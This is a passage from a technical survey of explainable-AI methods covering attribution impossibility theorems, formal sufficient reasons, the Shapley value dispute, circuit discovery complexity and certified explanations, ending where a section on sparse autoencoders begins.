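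### A user who tests hypotheses

The last two results show that an explanation fails somewhere, or near a point where the right advice changes direction. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that a large family of methods can fail at any input the user asks about.

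They treat the user as someone testing a hypothesis. Suppose the refused loan applicant wants to know whether a small increase in some feature would raise or lower her score. The null hypothesis is that the score rises with the feature near her current value, and the alternative is that it falls. She sees only the attribution φ, and rejects the null hypothesis with probability *h*(φ). Two numbers measure how well her rule works:

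- *specificity* is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the null hypothesis, that she correctly keeps it;
- *sensitivity* is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the alternative, that she correctly rejects the null hypothesis.

A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Tossing a coin scores ½ on both, and always rejecting scores 0 and 1. In fact, any rule that ignores the attribution has a specificity of exactly 1 minus its sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every complete and linear method, and every way of reading its attributions,

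specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The user therefore has no guarantee of doing better than guessing. "Complete" means that the method satisfies the adding-up axiom. "Linear" means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal averages satisfy both conditions. The team expects a similar result for conditional averages but has not proved it.

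The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary over an interval around the input, and the baseline sometimes falls outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image or a typical past applicant usually does. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough that, for any model in it, the class also contains models that behave the same way near the input and continue as straight lines outside. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions, but linear models cannot.

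### Two models with opposite slopes

An example with a single feature *t*, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0 illustrates the proof. Suppose the user wants to know what the model does between 0.5 and 1.5. Model A equals *t* on that interval, and Model B equals 2 − *t*. Below 0.5, a straight line connects each model to the value 3 at *t* = 0.

| *t* | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
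| Model B | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

With only one feature, completeness determines the attribution, which is *f*(1) − *f*(0) = 1 − 3 = −2 for both models. Yet raising *t* above 1 increases Model A's output and decreases Model B's.

Let *q* be the probability that the user rejects "the output rises" after seeing −2. She is right about Model A with probability 1 − *q*, so her specificity is at most 1 − *q*. She is right about Model B with probability *q*, so her sensitivity is at most *q*. Her specificity and sensitivity therefore add up to at most 1, as the theorem states.

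Changing Model A's value at the baseline from −2 to 1 − φ gives it any desired attribution φ. A value of 1 at the baseline gives an attribution of zero, even though the output responds to every small change in *t*. With several features, linearity makes it possible to apply the construction to one feature at a time. When the baseline is a population, adjusting the slope of the outer line brings the average output over the population to the required value.

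Researchers do read attributions in the way the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study by Ruishan Liu and others, who computed Shapley values for the eligibility rules of cancer trials and took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The theorem does not strictly apply if a rule is either kept or dropped, because it needs features with more than a few possible values. The inference is still unsafe, because a rule can raise the hazard ratio when combined with some rules and lower it when combined with others, and its average contribution can then be zero.

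### Small changes and typical models

Gradients avoid the problem for small enough changes because they do not depend on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who changes a feature by up to δ and wants to distinguish models whose output moves by at most δε/2 from models whose output moves by more than δε. When δ is small enough, the gradient separates the two groups perfectly, while complete and linear methods are still not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

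How small δ must be depends on the model, because a model can be flat at the input and rise steeply just beyond it. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of the feature, any δ up to ε/(2β) is small enough. Without such a limit, no single δ works for every differentiable model, so the success of gradients also depends on an assumption about the model.

The theorem concerns worst cases. Specificity and sensitivity are defined by the least favourable model in the class, and training may rarely produce anything like Model A. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rule this out, and they examine the possibility in two ways.

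They first take a simple family of models, *f*(*t*) = *atⁿ* − *t*, where *a* is drawn from the standard normal distribution, and ask how often the attribution at *t* = 1 has the wrong sign. The slope there is *na* − 1. If the baseline has a mean of zero, the attribution is *a*(1 − *m*) − 1, where *m* is the average of *tⁿ* over the baseline. The signs disagree when *a* lies between 1/*n* and 1/(1 − *m*). For *m* between ½ and 1, this happens for 25% to 50% of models. With *n* = 2 and a baseline that is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, it happens for 31%.

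They state this result without requiring the baseline to have a mean of zero, which matters. A single baseline at 0.9 also puts *m* between ½ and 1 when *n* = 2, but the attribution then has the wrong sign for only about 1% of models, because the baseline is so close to the input that the attribution behaves much like a gradient.

For the second test, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the origin of wines, and each of three image datasets. They explained 20 test examples per network. To find the right answer for a feature, they made 20 copies of the example with the feature's value spread over 10% of its range in each direction, and ran the network on all of them. They then checked whether an attribution could predict if raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually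 sensitive to the feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, possibly because those networks had learned fairly simple functions. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

The tabular results are more troubling than the image results, because lenders and doctors do ask what would happen if one measurement changed. Each image feature was a single pixel, and few people want to know the effect of changing one pixel by 10%. The planted-feature benchmarks tested whether methods could locate the evidence a network uses in an image. Some did so fairly well, but a method can do that without being able to predict the effect of a small change.

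### When an explanation rules out other models

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether attributions can be used to answer a fixed question. Günther and colleagues, in a paper now titled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation provides any information about the rest of the model. Their current abstract calls an explanation informative if it restricts the predictions of the functions that remain plausible.

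The formal definition starts with a class of functions that the user considers possible. Let *P* be the functions in this class that make the observed prediction at the input *x*₀, and let *E* be the functions in *P* for which the explanation is also correct. The explanation is informative if *E* has a lower Rademacher complexity than *P*. For a set of functions *F*, this complexity is the average, over random inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and random signs σᵢ = ±1, of

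max over *g* in *F* of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ *g*(*x*ᵢ).

The sum is large if some function in the set matches the random signs. A set that can fit any pattern has the highest possible complexity, and a set with one function has none, because the signs cancel on average.

This definition excludes some explanations that pass other tests. "The score is 0.38 because the model's output is 0.38" is perfectly faithful, but it removes no functions from *P*. Removing a few functions is not enough either. The gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, so learning that it is zero at *x*₀ rules out only trees with a boundary through that point.

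The verdict on a method depends on the class of functions:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree | Linear functions; functions with limits on slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of such trees, one per feature | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
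| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Some input with the opposite decision | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Nearest input with the opposite decision | – | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

An anchor is a rule that covers the applicant, such as "debt above £20,000 and income below £30,000", together with the share of covered cases that get the same decision. The last two rows are counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse the decision.

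If a function can be irregular at a small scale, its gradient at one point tells us nothing about its overall trend. For example, *t* + 0.001 sin(10,000*t*) never differs from *t* by more than 0.001, but its small wiggles give it a slope of 11 at zero, while the slope of *t* is 1.

Although SHAP averages over much of the input space, the SHAP values at *x*₀ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with *x*₀. A deep tree can fit any finite set of other points with leaves so small that they avoid the shared values and barely affect the average. The SHAP values therefore place no limit on the model's decisions for those other points.

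The result for sums of single-feature trees is the most surprising, because SHAP recovers each term of an additive model exactly, up to a constant. But if debt's term can jump anywhere, knowing its value at £40,000 gives no information about its value at £39,000. A refused applicant who learns that debt contributed −0.15 still learns something true about her own score. Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that an explanation should concern only the decision at hand. They answer that practical methods evaluate the model at other inputs anyway, and that nobody could judge an explanation without comparing it to other cases.

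Their standard is strict. If 99% of the applicants covered by an anchor are refused, someone who knows this can confidently predict that the next covered applicant will be refused. The anchor still counts as "not informative", because for any finite list of covered applicants, some deep tree approves them all and still refuses 99% of the region. An explanation that is "not informative" in this sense rules out no pattern of decisions at a finite set of other inputs, but it may still be useful for prediction.

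### Many equally accurate models

Training can produce many models that are about equally accurate but use the features differently, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Signal or noise?* measured how this affects attributions for networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points all performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. It was 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the signal should matter.

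The study mentions the axiom of implementation invariance, which applies only to networks that compute the same function. Two networks with similar accuracy may compute different functions, and their maps may differ for that reason. Each map could then be correct for its own network without reliably showing what matters in a heartbeat.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn the Rashomon effect into a theorem about rankings of correlated features. Their paper is a preprint by independent researchers from May 2026 and has not been through peer review. They would like a ranking to be

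- *faithful*, so that it places one feature above another whenever the model gives it a larger attribution;
- *stable*, so that it is the same for every model the training procedure might produce;
- *complete*, so that it decides every pair of features. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.

The proof is short and can be given with the earlier example of the bank that records debt in both pounds and euros. Two training runs can produce equally accurate models, one that relies more on the pounds column and one that relies more on the euros column. A complete ranking must put one column first, say pounds. If the ranking is also stable, it must put pounds first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the model that relies more on euros.

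The theorem applies only if two such models exist. They do when the features are interchangeable in the data, because swapping the two columns' roles in any model gives an equally accurate model with the attributions swapped. Correlation alone is not enough, because if one column were a much noisier copy of the other, training might always favour the cleaner one and the conflict would not arise.

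It is also unclear why one ranking should describe two models that use different features. An engineer debugging the deployed model needs only a ranking faithful to that model. Stability matters to someone who wants to know which features are important in general, or to an applicant who would be told a different reason for refusal after the bank retrained its model. Caraker and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining one model from explaining the whole class of models.

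Their remedy is to give up completeness. They average the size of the SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, so that interchangeable features get roughly equal scores and the method can report a tie. For the bank, the result would be that debt matters and the choice of currency is arbitrary. This describes the data and the training procedure, but would not reveal which column the deployed model uses.

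Caraker and colleagues also claim that 68% of 77 public datasets show unstable rankings, and that software has checked their proofs. Such a check can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for real models. The preprint misdescribes the work of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP satisfies both. The short proof does not depend on these claims, but the 68% figure needs independent confirmation.

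### Ways around the theorems

All of these results depend on the user knowing little about the model, so one remedy is to know more about it. For example, a bank can build its model so that the score never rises when debt rises. If *t* is debt in the two-slopes example, this rules out Model A, whose output rises once *t* passes 0.5, and leaves only one reading of an attribution of −2.

Limits on curvature or tree depth help in the same way, but someone has to verify that the model stays within them. Günther and colleagues point out that image classifiers with limited curvature can still be accurate and complex, so even an explanation that counts as informative may narrow the possibilities only slightly.

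Restricting the model to a simple class does not settle what counts as importance either. *Explainable AI needs formalization* notes that several methods return the weights themselves when the model is linear, and that those weights can assign importance to a suppressor variable.

Someone with a definite question can often skip the attribution and run the model. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output stays at zero or reaches at least ε somewhere as a feature moves by up to δ, and the output cannot change by more than *L* per unit. Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying *n* random values of the feature. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

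1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, the formula gives 92% after five queries. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a sensitivity above 90%. The refused applicant's question about debt involves only one feature, so a few runs with lower debt would answer it. Direct queries are less helpful for detecting a cue that nobody suspects, such as the timestamp in the X-ray images.

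An explanation can also cover a region instead of a single point. An anchor without exceptions does this, so it is informative for trees of any depth. The nearest counterfactual also covers a region, because every input closer than it must receive the original decision. Günther and colleagues show that gradients can be made informative in a similar way, if they come with a guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input and the model's slopes are bounded.

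The guarantee is hard to obtain. Practical programs search for a nearby input that reverses the decision but do not prove that it is the nearest. Sampling a thousand applicants covered by an anchor may turn up no exception even if one exists.

### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

The theorems assume that the method receives the true model and runs correctly. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers legally required explanations where the organisation giving them and the person receiving them may have opposing interests. The organisation chooses the method and its settings. For Model A, a baseline of 0 gives an attribution of −2 and a baseline of 0.9 gives +0.1, so a bank could report whichever suited it without stating anything false.

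An outside auditor could collect many decisions with their explanations and check that they are consistent. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes, which can become very large when there are many features. If each explanation applies only to a small region around one applicant, few of the cases an auditor sees will fall in the same region, so the auditor has little to compare.

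Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single decisions, in their current form, are unsuitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, including those under the European Union's AI Act. They would reconsider if the developer could show that the model was simple or that the explanation was locally stable.

Cynthia Rudin had drawn a stronger conclusion in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which urges developers to use readable models from the start. She argued that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in places, since a perfectly faithful one would equal the model. She also used the Rashomon effect to support her proposal. If a dataset admits many models of similar accuracy, there is a good chance that one is simple enough for a person to read.

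That argument is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as loan records and medical histories. A lender can train a readable model and measure how much accuracy it loses. If the loss is negligible, the impossibility theorems give the lender good reason to use the readable model, because the applicant can see directly how a change in her debt would affect the decision. For photographs and free text, the inputs are pixels and word fragments, and a short rule based on them would rarely be accurate or readable.

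## Explanations with proofs, from 2018

Sampling can find an exception to a rule about a model, but it cannot prove that no exception exists. Solvers can sometimes prove this. They are programs that take a set of conditions and either find values that meet all of them or prove that no such values exist. From about 2018, researchers in automated reasoning applied solvers to trained classifiers and accepted an explanation only when the solver had proved it for that model. This work became known as formal explainable AI.

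### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Most of these explanations are sets of features instead of scores. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a *sufficient reason* for a prediction *f*(*x*) as a set *S* of features such that

*f*(features in *S* from *x*, all others from *z*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible input *z*.

As long as the features in *S* keep their actual values, changing the other features cannot change the prediction. A *contrastive reason* is a set of features for which some new values change the prediction while all other features stay the same.

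For example, suppose a bank's model has three yes-or-no inputs: adequate income (*x*₁), a guarantor (*x*₂) and collateral (*x*₃). It approves a loan when *x*₁ AND (*x*₂ OR *x*₃) is true. An applicant with income and a guarantor but no collateral, (1, 1, 0), gets the loan. Her income and guarantor ensure approval with or without collateral, so {*x*₁, *x*₂} is a sufficient reason. It is minimal because neither feature can be dropped, and it is the only minimal sufficient reason. The minimal contrastive reasons are {*x*₁} and {*x*₂}, because she would be refused the loan if she lost either one. Researchers call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason and *irrelevant* otherwise. Collateral is irrelevant here, and it appears in no minimal contrastive reason either.

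The usual way to find a minimal sufficient reason is to fix every feature at its actual value and then free the features one at a time. Each time, the solver looks for an input that matches the applicant on every feature still fixed but gets a different decision. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the feature stays free. If it finds one, the feature returns permanently to its actual value. In this example, freeing collateral cannot change the decision, so collateral stays free. Freeing the guarantor allows (1, 0, 0) and freeing income allows (0, 1, 0), both of which the model refuses, so the minimal sufficient reason is {*x*₁, *x*₂}.

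The procedure takes *n* queries for *n* features, but its answer can depend on the order in which it tests them. An applicant with all three assets has two minimal sufficient reasons, {*x*₁, *x*₂} and {*x*₁, *x*₃}. The procedure drops whichever of guarantor and collateral it tests first.

For a neural network, a network verifier replaces the solver. It can give exact answers for ReLU networks and linear conditions. Practical verifiers often compute bounds on the output instead, which is faster but sometimes leaves a query undecided. Freed inputs usually range over a small interval around their actual values, so the proof covers only those intervals.

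Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, point out that the nearest wrong answer may not be the most dangerous one. Mistaking a "Stop" sign for "60 kph", for example, is more dangerous than mistaking it for "No passing". Their method, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the switch from "Stop" to "60 kph". A binary search then finds how many pixels from the top of the ranking can all change by up to ε while the score for "Stop" provably stays above the score for "60 kph". The search takes about ten queries for a thousand pixels. The remaining pixels are in effect a sufficient reason for "Stop", but only against "60 kph" and only for changes of up to ε. The ranking is a heuristic, so the proof does not show that this is the largest group of pixels that can safely change.

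### The dispute over Shapley values

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang used the definition of relevance to attack Shapley values. With marginal payoffs and every combination of inputs equally likely, Shapley's rule gives the approved applicant these values:

| Feature | In a minimal sufficient reason? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Income: yes | Yes | 5/12 |
| Guarantor: yes | Yes | 7/24 |
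| Collateral: no | No | −1/12 |

The values add up to 5/8, the difference between her output of 1 and the average output of 3/8. Collateral gets a non-zero value because learning that she has none can lower the expected output. The expected output falls from 3/8 to 1/4 if nothing else is known, and from 3/4 to 1/2 if only her income is known, but it does not change once her guarantor is known.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that the misrankings it describes occur for Boolean functions with any number of variables. In a decision tree from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the only irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

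The same problem arises with a slightly larger loan model. Suppose the bank also accepts savings, so the rule is *x*₁ AND (*x*₂ OR *x*₃ OR *x*₄). It refuses an applicant who has only income, (1, 0, 0, 0). The only minimal sufficient reason for the refusal is that she lacks all three forms of security. Her income is irrelevant, because without security she would be refused at any income. Yet income gets a Shapley value of 17/64, and each missing form of security gets −15/64.

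A defender of Shapley values could say that the positive sign prevents confusion by showing that her income counted in her favour. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects this argument because an irrelevant feature neither fixes the prediction nor helps to change it. That is correct under the definitions, but a more basic reply is that sufficient reasons and Shapley values describe different things. A sufficient reason identifies what guaranteed the decision, while a Shapley value measures how much a feature moved the expected output on average. Before the bank checks for security, knowing that the applicant has adequate income doubles her chance of approval from 7/16 to 7/8, so the Shapley value of 17/64 reflects a real effect.

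The conflict comes from the payoff, not from Shapley's rule. If a coalition earned 1 when it was a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise, the rule would give the approved applicant's features scores of (½, ½, 0), and every irrelevant feature in any model would get zero. The critique therefore shows that an ordinary SHAP ranking should not be read as a list of what decided the case, but it does not show that the ranking is wrong as a summary of average effects.

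### The cost of an exact answer

A proof can take an impractical amount of computation. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. They know of no such algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most doubt that one exists. A Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem is thought to be intractable even with a perfect solver for NP problems.

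Whether a query is tractable depends on the model, on whether the user wants a minimal reason or the smallest one, and on whether the guarantee allows exceptions. Bassan and colleagues combine their own results with earlier ones by Barceló, Arenas and others:

| Query | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A minimal sufficient reason, no exceptions | Tractable | One NP-hard verification query per feature |
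| The smallest sufficient reason, no exceptions | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| The smallest contrastive reason | Tractable | NP-hard |
| A minimal sufficient reason for one decision, exceptions allowed | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A minimal sufficient reason averaged over all decisions, exceptions allowed | Tractable if features are independent | Tractable over a fixed dataset |

A reason without exceptions may have to include nearly every feature, so researchers often ask for one that preserves the prediction with probability at least δ. Allowing exceptions complicates the task because it removes monotonicity, the property that adding features to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient. For the approved applicant, fixing income alone gives a 75% chance of approval, but fixing her lack of collateral as well lowers it to 50%.

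Without monotonicity, the procedure that frees one feature at a time can stop too early. Suppose a model refuses only applicants with exactly two of three assets, and the applicant has all three. Freeing any one asset leaves a 50% chance of approval, so with δ = 0.6 the procedure stops with all three features fixed. But the model approves 62.5% of all possible applicants, so fixing no features would also meet the threshold.

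The main finding of Bassan and colleagues is that monotonicity returns when the guarantee concerns the average over all decisions. The value of a set *S* is then the probability that the model makes the same decision for two applicants who match on *S*. In a matching group where the model approves a share *p*, this probability is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Splitting the group by another feature cannot lower the average, because this function is convex in *p*. In the three-feature model, the value for income alone is 0.81, and adding collateral raises it to 0.88. The one-at-a-time procedure therefore works again, even for a neural network if the average is over a fixed dataset.

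This is little help to the refused applicant, who asked about the decision in her own case. Using a fixed dataset is also a weakness, because sparse data causes trouble here as it did with conditional Shapley values for the diabetes patients. If no two records share a value for some measurement, that measurement alone counts as a perfect reason.

Bassan and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a δ-sufficient reason for a single decision whose size is within any bounded factor of the smallest, even when the dataset has only one record.

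### The cost of finding circuits

Finding circuits inside a network can also be computationally hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies networks of fully connected layers, which are also components of transformers. One problem it analyzes is finding a circuit, within a given size limit, that by itself reproduces the network's output on a given input. Many versions of this problem are NP-hard. They remain hard for shallow networks, and several kinds of approximation are hard too.

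These results concern the worst case, so trained networks may be easier to analyze than the networks in the proofs. Adolfi and colleagues doubt this because practical search methods often return circuits that are inconsistent with one another or with the model.

They also identify a modest query that is tractable. If neurons are removed one by one in a fixed order, the circuit works at the start and fails by the end, so removing some neuron along the way must break it. Binary search finds such a neuron in about 17 tests for 100,000 neurons. The circuit left just before that removal contains one neuron known to be essential, but it may also contain thousands that contribute nothing.

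Hadad and colleagues define stronger kinds of minimality and use a toy network to show that they differ. Six units feed an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are on. Unit 1 copies input *x*₂, units 2 and 3 copy *x*₁, units 4 and 5 are on when the inputs differ, and unit 6 is always off. Units 2 and 3 cancel, as do units 4 and 5, so the network returns *x*₂.

| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
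|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one unit breaks it | All six units |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one unit breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Smallest | No working circuit has fewer units | 1 |

A search that removes one unit at a time can get stuck at the set of units 1, 2 and 3, although unit 1 alone is enough. Monotonicity fails here too, because adding unit 2 to unit 1 gives a set that is not enough.

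### Certified circuits

Hadad and colleagues call their guarantee over a region of inputs *input robustness*. To prove it, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, and a verifier checks that the two outputs stay within the tolerance. They also certify *patching robustness*, which means that the circuit stays within the tolerance when everything outside it is given any set of values that the network could produce from inputs in a given region. Researchers usually set the outside values to zero or to an average, and a circuit that works with one choice may fail with another.

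Certifying both kinds of robustness together can restore monotonicity. Suppose a circuit works whatever values the units outside it take. Adding one of those units to the circuit sets it to its true value for the current input, which the proof already covered, so the larger circuit also works. Removing units one at a time then produces a subset-minimal circuit.

The argument needs two conditions. The region used for patching must contain the region of inputs, and any values that units can take separately must also be possible together. The second condition can fail in real networks, since two units that compute the same thing always take the same value.

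Hadad and colleagues tested four small image networks, searching for a separate circuit for each batch of three images. They treated single neurons as the components in the handwritten-digit network and convolutional filters as the components in the other three.

| Task | Components in network | Circuit size, sampled / certified | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
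| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits were robust because the search kept only circuits that passed verification. The informative result is that they needed at most about three extra components on average. The sampling method took under half a second, but it checked each circuit only on the three images in the batch. A method that also tried random perturbations of those images would be a fairer comparison and might have rejected many of the fragile circuits.

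Certified circuits also grow with the region they cover. For the digits, allowing each pixel to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01 raised the average size from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so the circuits included almost every neuron. The circuits certified with patching for CIFAR-10 were also large, averaging 65.6 of 72 filters, although circuits found by setting values outside the circuit to zero were about the same size.

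In the classification tasks, the certificate compares only the score of the correct class. A circuit could match the network on that score and still give another class a higher score, so the proof does not guarantee that the circuit predicts the same class as the network.

Hadad and colleagues' largest network has about 273,000 parameters, based on the layer sizes they list. They acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models and expect their method to scale as verifiers improve.

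*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead offers a guarantee about the stability of the search procedure. Circuit discovery can return different components if someone adds or removes a few examples, so the method repeats the search on random subsets of the data. It keeps or drops a component only when the results are consistent enough that a bounded number of edits to the data could not change the decision, and otherwise abstains. The guarantee does not cover correctness, since a procedure that returned the same arbitrary circuit for every dataset would also be stable. *Certified Circuits* also reports that its circuits are smaller and work better on unfamiliar data, which is empirical evidence for them separate from the guarantee.

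### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

An explanation can also make a proof about a network easier. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can prove each network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92%. However, the length of such a proof grows exponentially with the length of the input sequence.

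In these networks, an attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues turned this account into programs that read a network's weights and compute a lower bound on its accuracy, and they proved that the bound holds for any weights. Where the account leaves part of the network unexplained, the programs assume that part's worst possible behaviour.

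| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the paths through the network separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| As above, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The 95.3% proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every input. It mainly needs sequences with at most three distinct numbers, because it can assume the worst order and composition for the rest.

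The bound is a stricter test of the explanation than the usual experiments on a sample of inputs, because a false claim about the weights worsens the worst case. But a weak bound does not prove that the explanation is false. Gross and colleagues found small, patternless errors throughout the networks. In practice these errors nearly cancel, but the proof has to allow for the case where they all do harm, and the losses accumulate from one component to the next. These networks had about 8,300 parameters, one layer and one attention head, and deeper networks have many more places for such errors to accumulate.

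### Certificates from sampling

Guarantees can be obtained for larger models if they allow exceptions and a small chance of error. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) keep the quarter of the features that an attribution ranks highest, mask the rest, and test whether restoring a few masked features changes the prediction. In one of their examples, an image classifier predicted "loggerhead sea turtle" from only the patches that LIME selected from a photograph, but restoring three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

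An explanation is *hard stable* at radius *r* if restoring any set of up to *r* features leaves the prediction unchanged. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) guaranteed this property by averaging the model's outputs over randomly masked copies of the input. The guarantee applies to the averaged model, not the original. If each feature survives the masking with probability λ, the guarantee covers at most 1/(2λ) restored features. Covering even two features requires λ = ¼, which lowers accuracy considerably.

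Jin and colleagues replace "any set" with a proportion. Their *stability rate* is the share of possible additions of up to *r* features that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate it, they try *N* random additions and count. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

*N* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.05, that means 738 runs, however many features or parameters the model has. Showing only that at most 5% of additions change the prediction, with 95% confidence, takes 59 runs if none of them changes it.

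This independence from model size let Jin and colleagues certify attributions for a vision transformer, ResNet50 (about 25 million parameters), and the language model RoBERTa (about 125 million in its smaller standard version). On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and every method beat random selection. On text, the methods were harder to tell apart.

A high stability rate does not mean that the selected features explain the original prediction. The definition compares the masked input with slightly less masked versions of it, so the selected patches of the turtle photograph could be perfectly stable even if the model labelled them "coral reef". If a model gave the same answer to every input, all explanations of it would be stable.

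The exceptions can also be numerous. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and select 49, which leaves about 530,000 ways to restore up to three of the others. Certifying that at most 5% of these change the prediction still allows more than 26,000 exceptions. Nearly all of the 530,000 restore exactly three patches, so the certificate guarantees almost nothing about restoring just one.

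## Sparse autoencoders against known features and random baselines, from 2022

The methods so far explain a model in units that someone has already chosen, such as a pixel, an applicant's debt or a single neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its units from a layer's activations alone. These units are directions meant to stand for concepts. If the directions are wrong, any circuit or label that researchers build on them is wrong too.

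### Superposition and the training of an SAE

The case for SAEs rests on the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and others studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A layer with *n* units has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. If few concepts are present at a time, the overlaps do little harm, and the network can store far more concepts than it has units. Each activation vector is then a sum

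*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ,

where the *f*ⱼ are the directions (called features in this literature), *m* is much larger than *n*, and nearly all the *a*ⱼ are zero for any one input.

An SAE tries to reverse this sum. Its encoder computes the latents *z* = ReLU(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc), and its decoder rebuilds the activation as *x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec. Each column of *W*_dec is the SAE's estimate of one feature. Training minimises the average of

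‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second sums the sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Several newer designs control sparsity differently. TopK keeps only the *k* largest latents for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, so some inputs get more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs also require the first few latents to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

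The true features do not appear in the loss, so an SAE can minimise it and still fail to recover them. Suppose a network has a feature for "fruit" and another for "lemon", at right angles and both of length 1, and "lemon" is only ever active together with "fruit". A correct SAE has one latent for each, and its sparsity penalty is λ for an apple and 2λ for a lemon. A second SAE has a latent for "fruit" and a latent that points halfway between the two features. It also reconstructs everything perfectly, but a lemon activates only one latent, at size √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second SAE, whose "fruit" latent does not activate on lemons, a failure researchers call feature absorption.

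### What dictionary learning guarantees

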